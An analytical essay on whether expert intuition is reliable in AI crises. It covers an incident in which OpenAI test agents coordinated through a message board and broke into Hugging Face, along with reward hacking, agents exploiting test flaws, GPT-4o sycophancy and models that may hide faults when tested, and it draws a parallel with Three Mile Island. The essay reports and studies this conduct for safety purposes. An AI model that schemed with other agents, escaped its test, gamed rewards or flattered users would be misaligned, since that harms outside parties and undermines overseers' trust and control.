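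The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. An engineer who knew this and reasoned from what the agents stood to gain would have seen no motive for the attack.

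Noticing that agents are breaking a rule is much easier than understanding why. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, that checking what agents have been doing "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Still, the staff on June 27 already knew, without better monitoring, that agents were communicating, and they had to decide how serious it was.

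### Was it intuition?

None of the published accounts shows that anyone at OpenAI relied on intuition. The technical report gives the June 27 advice but not the reasons for it. The staff may have recognised a familiar kind of event, a test producing odd traffic, and responded as they normally would, which would fit the recognition-primed decision model. They may also have followed a written procedure or argued about the question for hours.

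One is that the leaders who approved the July repairs had not heard about the message board, although other people in the company had. Another is that nobody had clear authority to stop a test because of strange agent behaviour, and OpenAI now plans to specify who can. Commercial pressure may also have mattered. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a summary of a *New York Times* report about two employees who had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. If they based their decision on the schedule, better intuition would not have changed it.

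Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote that everyone responsible for advanced AI, including governments and safety researchers, is "completely unprepared". Marcus called for OpenAI's management to be replaced. OpenAI itself concedes only that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

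By June 27 the on-call staff already knew about the message board and the movement through the network, so critics can cite those facts without relying on hindsight. But it is hindsight to assume that the staff should have foreseen an attack on another company. OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which would help in judging the staff's advice. A test designed to provoke hacking may produce many harmless alerts, and one bad outcome does not prove that the advice was careless.

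But the staff did not need to foresee the attack to recommend a pause. They only needed to recognise that nobody could say what the agents would do, and pausing a test does far less harm than a break-in. So the criticism of the June advice is fairly strong. The criticism of the leaders who restarted the tests on July 7 is weaker, because they lacked a crucial fact that their own organisation had. In their case the fault lies more with how the company passed on information than with anyone's judgment of the agents.

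OpenAI has since introduced a rule for serious alerts. If the safety, security and research staff on call cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They no longer have to work out what the agents are trying to do before stopping them.

### Six judgments compared

The table sorts six other decisions that an AI crisis demands the same way, using Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The grades in the last column are reasoned estimates, not measurements of how accurate experts have been.

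| Judgment | Regularity | Feedback | Past cases | Trust earned by quick expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical containment | High | Minutes or hours for a known hole, much slower for a missed one | Very many | High for closing known holes, moderate for declaring a system safe |
| Outside notification | High for software flaws, less clear for harm done by a developer's own agents | Usually hours or days | Many for flaws, very few for agents | High for flaws, moderate for agents |
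| Public communication | Moderate | Fast but ambiguous | Many for ordinary breaches, few for AI | Moderate for stating facts, low for predicting the effect |
| Reading a model's aims | Uncertain, and it changes between models | Weeks, and often incomplete | Very few | Low |
| Forecasting its next abilities | Some in the general trend, little in particular abilities | Weeks or months | Few, each with a different model | Low |
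| Predicting rivals' and governments' reactions | Low | Weeks to years, and open to argument | Few that are comparable | Low |

Judgments about notifying outsiders are fairly well grounded in experience because much of the practice follows established custom. People who find a flaw in someone else's software normally tell the maker privately first, and OpenAI did so the day after it opened its investigation. It had far less precedent for telling another company that OpenAI's own agents had attacked it. The message about the credentials was more useful than its senders could have known, because the reply revealed the source of the attack. Warnings can bring back information that neither side has alone, which is a reason to contact others early, even before the senders understand the situation.

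Public communication is more deceptive because it seems to offer the quick feedback that builds skill. People respond to a statement within hours, but their responses mainly show whether they liked the story. The blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes how Hugging Face used a freely available Chinese model to analyse the attack after leading commercial models refused to help. Delangue then shared commentary that praised the Chinese model's "heroic stand". The agents had already taken what they were seeking, and Hugging Face only used the model to help reconstruct what they had done. Judged by the coverage, the communication was skilful, but it left some readers with a false picture.

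Other consequences take longer to appear. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about a month after the company's announcement. A communications team that learns only from the first day's headlines may get better at winning good coverage without getting better at keeping regulators' trust. The team can also describe which systems an intruder reached more reliably than it can explain what an AI agent was trying to do, because nobody has had much chance to practise judging an agent's aims.

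Specific forecasts of a model's abilities have to be separated from general ones. When OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, it was in effect predicting that the agents could not get out again, and they did so within about a day. In general terms, people had predicted the incident for years. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* treats it as thoroughly predictable and expresses surprise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". But someone can rightly expect that AI agents will one day break out of a test without knowing whether particular agents will do so this week. The general prediction came from argument, not from remembering similar cases, so its success is no evidence that anyone has reliable intuition about such events.

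Reactions by rivals and governments resemble the political events that Tetlock's experts forecast poorly over the long term. Some of the signs that would help predict these reactions are also secret. In August 2026, the Trump administration and leading AI companies discussed a framework under which the companies would submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. According to Forlini, the administration decided not to publish the framework or name the companies taking part, so outsiders could not use its rules to predict how the government would treat the next incident.

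Events can also move faster than expert commentary. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* urges AI companies to support a coordinated slowdown and warns that arranging one would take a long time. A day later its author called that passage obsolete, because more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. This is only an anecdote, and the letter did not arrange a slowdown. A negotiator who has dealt with one regulator for years may still predict that regulator's next request quite well. The low grade applies to guesses about how several companies and governments will respond to one another after an event none of them has faced before.

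### Is any crisis wholly new?

One objection is that no crisis is entirely new, so experts always have something to recognise. The Hugging Face incident had many familiar parts. Security staff knew about software flaws and passwords carelessly left on the internet. AI researchers knew about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as its designers intended. About a decade earlier, OpenAI had described a program meant to win a boat race that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Someone who knew about both reward hacking and break-ins might have guessed that a capable enough model would break in somewhere to improve its score.

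This objection is partly right. The incident combined known parts in a new way, and OpenAI needed no new science to describe it afterwards. People who understand those parts also start with an advantage over everyone else.

But the commander at the burning chemical plant also knew how the parts affected each other. At OpenAI, the unfamiliar part was what happened when agents that cheat could also communicate. An isolated agent's discoveries disappear when its run ends, but agents could build on what others posted to the message board. METR found that some agents even ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. Experience with reward hacking would have misled experts here, since they usually picture a model that does whatever raises its own score.

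OpenAI concluded that the behaviour of agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it may require several specialist teams. An alert can easily reach people who recognise only the part of the problem they understand.

### How new models make old experience expire

The objection's second weakness is that it assumes what experts learned from earlier cases is still true. Fire behaves as it did twenty years ago, so a fire commander's early fires still count as experience, but AI developers keep replacing their models, and each generation may respond differently to the same situation.

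In May, an agent at OpenAI left a note asking whether anyone had a missing file. By July, only weeks later, agents were using such notes to organise a break-in. When OpenAI reviewed part of the research model's training, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents, such as passing on data, had risen sharply. Someone who only counted cases would have missed this rise, because the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant.

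Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common during training, partly because training had sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI reports that most cheating it sees involves simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website, but that the cheating has become more complex as models have improved. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test, copied the original and received a high reward.

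Even the same model can behave very differently in another setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products instead of the bare test set-up. Staff who had learned what to expect from those products could have badly underestimated how often the same model would attack in a test.

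A simple calculation illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that people see n instructive cases with each generation of models, and that a share s of what they learn from one generation still holds for the next. However many generations they have worked with, their usable experience cannot exceed

E = n(1 + s + s² + …) = n / (1 − s)

If 90 percent of experience carries over from one generation of AI systems to the next, a veteran can build up at most ten generations' worth of usable experience. If half carries over, the limit is two, so someone who has worked with ten generations has just under twice the usable experience of a newcomer who knows only the current one. The true share is unknown and must differ from task to task. It is probably close to 100 percent for revoking credentials and much lower for guessing what an agent is trying to do.

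There may also be very little time to learn about any one model. According to Willison, OpenAI began training the highly persistent model on June 11, and staff reported it shut down by July 23. Someone would have had to see almost one clear case a day throughout those six weeks to collect the 37 or so needed to learn a sign that is right 70 percent of the time.

Outdated experience can mislead people as well as fail to help them, and the formula doesn't account for this. Someone who had watched agents exchange harmless notes throughout May would have had real cases to support the belief that notes are harmless, and on June 27 would have held it more confidently than a colleague who had never seen a note.

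Broad lessons from earlier AI systems stay useful longer than specific impressions of them. The boat-racing program and the agents of 2026 had almost nothing in common technically, but both pursued a score in ways their designers had not intended. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any agent stuck on an impossible task, though an engineer can't use it to predict how far the agent will go.

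Developers can also replace some lost experience quickly. They can run thousands of agents on a new model and read what the agents did, so a behaviour that appears in one run in a hundred soon becomes familiar. Coordinated break-ins are much rarer, so a developer will probably be using a different model by the time it has seen enough of them to learn the signs.

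## Does working closely with language models build reliable intuition about them?

Few jobs offer as much practice as working with a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A fire commander may wait weeks for a serious fire, but someone who uses a model all day can try a hundred requests and see each answer within seconds. Learning a sign that is right 70 percent of the time takes about 37 cases, which a heavy user can see in a morning. Heavy users and researchers ought therefore to develop good intuition wherever valid signs exist.

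Working closely with language models builds reliable intuition for at least one task, telling AI-written articles from human ones. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested this with 300 articles in five batches, pairing each human article with an AI-written one of the same title. In the first batch, four people with little or no experience of using models for writing detected 57 percent of the AI articles and mistook about half of the human ones for AI. Five people who often used models for writing detected 93 percent and rarely mistook a human article for AI. When these five voted on all 300 articles, they misjudged one.

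The experts were given no training and were never told which answers were right. They probably learned at work, since someone who edits AI text all day knows where it came from. They recognised words that models overuse and formulaic sentence structures. The inexperienced group relied on false signs, such as any unusual word or a neutral tone, but felt almost as confident, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experts.

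Some of this skill depended on the particular model. One of the five experts detected at least 87 percent of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17 percent in the fourth, whose AI articles came from o1-pro, a newer kind of model that reasons at length before it answers. Another expert, who had never used Anthropic's model Claude, wrongly labelled 30 percent of the human articles as AI-written in the batch that included Claude's. These failures didn't show in the vote because the other experts did well. Five people are a small sample, and recognising a model's style is easier than predicting what the model will do.

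### The update that "felt" slightly off

In spring 2025 ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-4o and, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million users a week. OpenAI was preparing an update that combined several changes, one of which used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The updated model was sycophantic and flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

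OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update. Automated tests measured the model's answers to fixed sets of questions. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with other users'. Experienced staff also talked with the model in long sessions they called "vibe checks" to get a feel for how it behaved.

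Automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some staff said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although employees had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of staff unease alone, and it chose to launch.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

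Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If so, the testers resembled the nurses who sensed an infection before they could say what they had noticed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but that managers approved it because users of that version came back more often. In both accounts, people who knew the model well noticed something that the measurements had not shown.

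Willison (2025) thought that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI agreed that launching was the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results looked good.

One success doesn't show that the testers' intuition is reliable. OpenAI has not disclosed how often they felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, or felt comfortable with a bad one. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems.

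OpenAI had also made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A tester could know from thousands of conversations how the model normally talked, but had at most five releases to learn from about whether "slightly off" meant serious trouble. The testers' unease was therefore good evidence that something had changed, but weaker evidence of how much harm it would do. It was still enough to justify a short delay, which would have been a minor setback for OpenAI.

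Users also had plenty of experience with ChatGPT, but their approval was a misleading measure of its quality. Flattery feels good immediately, while the harm from bad advice comes later, often where OpenAI can't see it. People who judge a model by how satisfying they find its answers are learning in what Hogarth called a wicked environment.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can also misjudge whether a model is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 software developers worked on 246 real tasks, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average. For each one, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in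 AI assistant.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24 percent. After the trial, they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39 percent, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38 percent.

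The same developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They had learned something from each finished task about how long such work takes. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so more hours of ordinary work would not have shown them whether AI was saving time.

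The trial was small, its tools are long out of date, and the developers knew their projects unusually well, which left AI less room to help. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers 4 percent less, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

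In a later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned every participant one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The belief that AI saves developers time has therefore probably become true, but developers in the early 2025 trial held it just as firmly when it was false.

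Knowing about this error may make people more cautious. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

### Guessing what else a model can do

During an AI crisis, people have to infer what a model might do next from what it has already done. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied a simple version of this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments and trained a program to imitate these revisions. They then compared the program's estimates with eight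 models' actual performance.

Suppose b is a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will get a question right. The person scores b if it does and α(1 − b) if it doesn't. Trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one count equally when α is 1, but trusting a wrong answer counts far more when α is 99, as it would for someone who relies on a model only when at least 99 percent sure it is right.

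When both mistakes counted equally, people's expectations matched the performance of GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, better than that of any other. When misplaced trust counted most, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, one of the smallest. The difference is slight, but it suggests that good answers from a strong model lead people to trust it on questions it gets wrong. Success on one question doesn't guarantee success on a similar one. Another model, for instance, correctly tracked soccer players as they swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical puzzle.

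The participants were paid members of the public who had seen a single answer, and the models are obsolete, so the result can't be applied directly to experts in 2026. But the difficulty may persist. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models' errors as local and opaque, meaning a model can answer one question correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly for no obvious reason. If so, people learn less from working with a model than with a human colleague, because each success predicts performance on only a narrow range of tasks.

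Asking a model whether it will succeed is not a reliable substitute for intuition, because models can misjudge their own abilities. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents estimate their chances of completing a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent success rate.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

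Researchers who train models see much more than users do, but some results surprise them too. Training a model on examples with one narrow flaw can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and found that the researchers they surveyed had failed to predict it. But surprising results attract the most attention, so this failure is weak evidence of how often researchers are wrong in general.

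*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) measured this more systematically. The researchers took 45 pairs of research ideas from published papers and asked 25 experts in language processing which idea in each pair had performed better. Five experts judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 48.9 percent of the pairs, about as often as a coin flip. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, raised accuracy to only 60 percent.

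The test had only 45 pairs, so the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 63 percent. Wen and colleagues had also chosen the pairs to be challenging. But the experts hardly seem to have shared an intuition. On average, an expert agreed with the group's majority 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for five people flipping coins.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also did no better than chance at first on a larger set of 1,585 pairs. After training on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right 77 percent of the time. The outcomes were therefore partly predictable, but GPT-4.1 needed thousands of known results to learn how to predict them. A researcher who followed 50 such comparisons a year would take 120 years to see 6,000. Reading papers helps less than it could, because researchers seldom publish ideas that failed.

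Newer models do better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 percent of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results overall, but for 94 percent on a task about toxic comments and 39 percent on one about dog breeds. No people made predictions for comparison. The wide range suggests that intuition that works well for one kind of experiment may be unreliable for another.

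Misalignment is still hard for models to predict. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested predictions of whether training a model on certain data would make it more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in some other way. Claude Fable 5 was right 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A more structured method was right about 70 percent of the time. It combined an AI system's ratings of harmful patterns in the data with how often each fault had appeared in earlier experiments. The study measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model acts in conversation, but the result suggests that emergent misalignment follows patterns that people could learn with enough cases.

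People also do better when someone has gathered the evidence for them. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people read packets of evidence on 100 AI-related advances and answered 73 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o. The researchers recruited them after many of the events had happened, so some may have half-remembered the answers, even though they were asked to skip any events they recognised. They were also reasoning from documents, which is different from trusting an intuition.

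### Forecasts by people close to the technology

The best evidence that closeness to AI improves judgment comes from forecasts of its overall progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

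Most of these forecasts depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so everyone who expected rapid progress was right about many things at once, and their successes are weaker evidence of insight than independent successes would be. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, which would have made them look perceptive in this period even if they had no special insight.

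Working closely with AI did not help researchers predict its progress in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

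Todd attributes his misses to how he read trends. He had assumed progress would fall between the older, slower trend and the newer one. He had also overlooked that, on a hard test, a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes. This is good evidence for writing forecasts down and checking them, but it has little to do with a feel for how models behave.

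### What daily use leaves out

People who work with models get most of their feedback from ordinary requests with quick answers. They can learn from this feedback how a model writes, which common tasks it handles well and when its tone has changed. An AI crisis is more likely to involve behaviour they seldom see.

Some of it is simply rare. If a model does something dangerous in a share p of its conversations, the chance that a person sees no example in n conversations is

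P = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model fails in a harmful way once in 10,000 conversations. A tester who has had 1,000 conversations with it still has a 90 percent chance of never having seen the failure, and may honestly feel, from real experience, that the model is safe. But if 500 million people each have one conversation a week, the failure will happen about 50,000 times a week.

Developers can also miss much of what an AI agent does on a long task, because they can check whether the finished program works but may never read the hundreds of steps that produced it. *SWE-chat* (2026) cites reports that agents succeed at half of the coding tasks that take people 12 hours, and notes that there was little evidence on how often agents fail in real use or how users cope. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves over days by sending messages to one another, which a person chatting with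 a single copy of the model could not have seen.

Experience is most misleading if a model behaves differently when someone is watching. Chen and colleagues warn that repeatedly retraining a model whenever it fails a safety test may teach it to hide the fault rather than correct it. Testers would then see fewer problems each time and grow more confident in a model that was no safer, so more practice with the same tests would make their intuition worse.

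Researchers can get some of the missing feedback by predicting how a model will behave in real use and then checking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model. The researchers simulated its use and publicly registered numerical forecasts before the release. They registered improved forecasts later, before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. Testers could test their hunches the same way by writing down, before each release, whether they expect serious trouble. With one prediction per release and five releases a year, a tester would need more than seven years to collect 37 cases.

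## How did good training mislead the operators at Three Mile Island?

Someone who learns about a language model from ordinary conversations may be unprepared for its behaviour in rare ones. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania faced a similar problem in 1979. They had passed their examinations, and when the alarms sounded they reacted quickly and as their instructors had taught them. Their reaction turned a minor fault into what was then the worst accident in commercial nuclear power.

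The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, investigated for six months. It found that the plant had contained most of the radiation and that the effects on physical health would be negligible. But the accident severely damaged the reactor, at an estimated cost of one to two billion dollars.

### The reactor and its pressurizer

A nuclear reactor heats water by splitting uranium atoms. At Three Mile Island, pumps pushed water past the hot uranium fuel, known as the core, and around a closed loop. High pressure kept this water from boiling. It heated a separate supply of water, which turned to steam and drove a turbine.

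The pressurizer was a large tank connected to the loop. It normally held about 800 cubic feet of water, with 700 cubic feet of steam above it as a cushion. Operators controlled the pressure in the whole loop by heating or cooling the tank. If water filled the tank, a condition called "going solid", they would lose the cushion. Pressure would then be hard to control and might damage the equipment.

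A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened when the pressure rose too high. If it stuck open, operators could close a backup, the block valve. If the loop lost water, emergency pumps could inject about 1,000 gallons a minute. The core needs water even after a reactor shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6 percent of what the reactor produced while running.

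### The first eight minutes

Shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water for making steam stopped. With less heat leaving the loop, the water in it grew hotter and expanded, which raised the pressure. As designed, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump failed.

The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. The plant's owners had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

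More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the room, later told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

With the valve open, the pressure fell. But after 48 seconds the water level in the pressurizer began to rise, at first because the operators were adding water faster than it was escaping. At two minutes the emergency pumps started automatically, and the level kept rising. Two or three minutes later, the other operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later said he had thought there was too much injection and that "we were soon going to have a solid system".

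The loop was in fact losing water. Between five and six minutes into the accident, the pressure fell low enough for the water to start boiling. Steam takes up much more room than the water it comes from, so bubbles in the loop pushed water into the pressurizer and raised its level further. Boiling milk rises in a pan in much the same way, without any milk being added. The operators thought the loop was too full and began to drain it.

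Eight minutes into the accident, someone noticed that the backup for the failed water supply was blocked by two closed valves. A maintenance tag had covered one of the lights that would have shown this. Faust opened the valves. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it gave the crew another problem to think about while the relief valve stayed open.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped or drained away, more than a third of what the loop could hold. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. Full injection could have supplied three times that much, but the operators had reduced the flow, and it replaced less than a third of the loss. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if they had not cut the injection, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

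### Two hours of missed signs

The temperature of the drain pipe below the relief valve should have revealed the leak. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and another required operators to shut the block valve at 130°F. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the pipe was always hot and the crew had learned to disregard this sign. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered earlier readings of around 200°F. When the temperature rose far above that, eventually to 285°F, he thought the relief valve had opened only briefly and the pipe was still cooling. A newcomer who knew only the written procedure might have shut the block valve.

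At 4:11 an alarm indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building, and at 4:20 instruments picked up signs of steam in the core. George Kunder, a technical superintendent, arrived at about 4:45 and was surprised to find the water level very high and the pressure low. He had never seen the two together, and neither had the operators, in the plant or in training.

The operators knew that something strange was happening but kept believing that the loop had plenty of water. Sticking to a first diagnosis despite evidence against it is called a fixation error, and psychologists have studied related errors in the laboratory.

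Soon after five o'clock, the pumps that drove water through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators followed their training and shut the pumps down to protect them from damage, two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. By about six o'clock some of the fuel's metal casing had burst.

During a conference call shortly after six, a representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, asked whether the block valve was shut. Someone went to find out and reported that it was. The operators closed it at 6:22, but the commission could not establish whether the question prompted them. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew had run out of other ideas.

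The crew seem not to have understood the accident even after they closed the valve. They did not turn the injection back up for almost another hour, and did not keep it at a high rate until 8:26. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water.

### What the operators had learned

Keeping the pressurizer from filling was a sound rule in normal operation. A high level there had always meant that the loop had enough water. The level is also a good guide in many accidents, because level and pressure usually fall together when water leaks from elsewhere in the loop. They don't when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the level was a highly valid cue, but the operators had not learned where it stopped being valid.

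The operators' training met the standard set by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the plant's candidates scored above the national average in its licensing examinations. But the Kemeny Commission found the training inadequate and blamed it for much of the accident's seriousness. The standard was low enough that candidates could fail the emergency procedures section and still pass, and the course spent little time on how a reactor works. Good scores showed that the operators had learned what they were taught, but not that it would be enough in an accident.

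In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered diagnosis the operators' essential skill and simulation the best way to learn it. Yet operators spent only 5 percent of their training time on simulators. The Babcock & Wilcox simulator, where they practised emergencies, could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. The simulator course also did not cover accidents in which several things went wrong at once.

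More practice on that simulator might have made matters worse. Mike Derivan was a shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls that candidates failed the company's certification test if they did not control the injection as taught. He compares the operators to someone who learns to drive on a simulator that models ice incorrectly. In the simulator, turning the wheel away from a skid always works, and the instructor fails anyone who does otherwise. The driver then crashes on a real icy road.

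For this kind of accident, the simulator was what Hogarth called a wicked environment, because each successful exercise made the operators more confident in the wrong response.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Derivan knew how convincing the training was because his own crew had made the same mistake. On September 24, 1977, Davis-Besse lost the water supply for its steam generators and its relief valve stuck open. The pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the crew cut the injection. By Derivan's account, five licensed operators took part in the decision or accepted it. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, Derivan had worked out what was wrong and the crew closed the block valve.

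Derivan diagnosed the problem correctly, but the reactor was also running at only 9 percent of full power, compared with 97 percent at Three Mile Island, so its fuel had much less heat to lose. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer later wrote that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core.

Several people saw the danger. In November 1977 Kelly, another engineer at the company, wrote a memo suggesting clearer guidance on injection. Nine days later a colleague, Walters, replied that the Davis-Besse crew had responded correctly, given their training. According to Derivan, Walters and the company's training department still assumed that pressure and water level would move in the same direction during a leak. Kelly's memo had not pointed out that pressure and level had moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse.

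In early 1978 a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company in the strongest terms to give operators clear instructions. An official at the regulator had already warned that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis of cases where the water level rises while pressure falls, and waited nine months for an answer. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox also did not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors.

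Like the pumping station fire, the accident was therefore new to the people in charge but not to everyone they could have reached. It should not have been surprising either, because a government study published in 1974 had found that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks that regulators and the industry focused on. The Kemeny Commission judged from the study's figures that the country's 400 or more reactor-years of operation should already have produced an accident like this one.

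### Who was to blame?

Other investigations had concluded that the fundamental cause was operator error, since the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. The Kemeny Commission accepted this but thought it did not explain why the operators acted as they did. It considered an accident of this kind "eventually inevitable" given the poor training, confusing procedures, badly designed control room and unheeded warnings.

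Malone and colleagues went further, concluding that the errors "were not due to operator deficiencies." They built a full-size model of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through what they had done in the first 150 minutes. A short operator standing at the front could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the room's vertical panels. Labels were so poor that operators had made 800 changes to them. But Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Kemeny Commission, wrote in a separate statement that the plant's instruments were adequate for diagnosing the accident. In his view, the control room displayed only part of the instruments' range, and the operators misinterpreted some of the readings.

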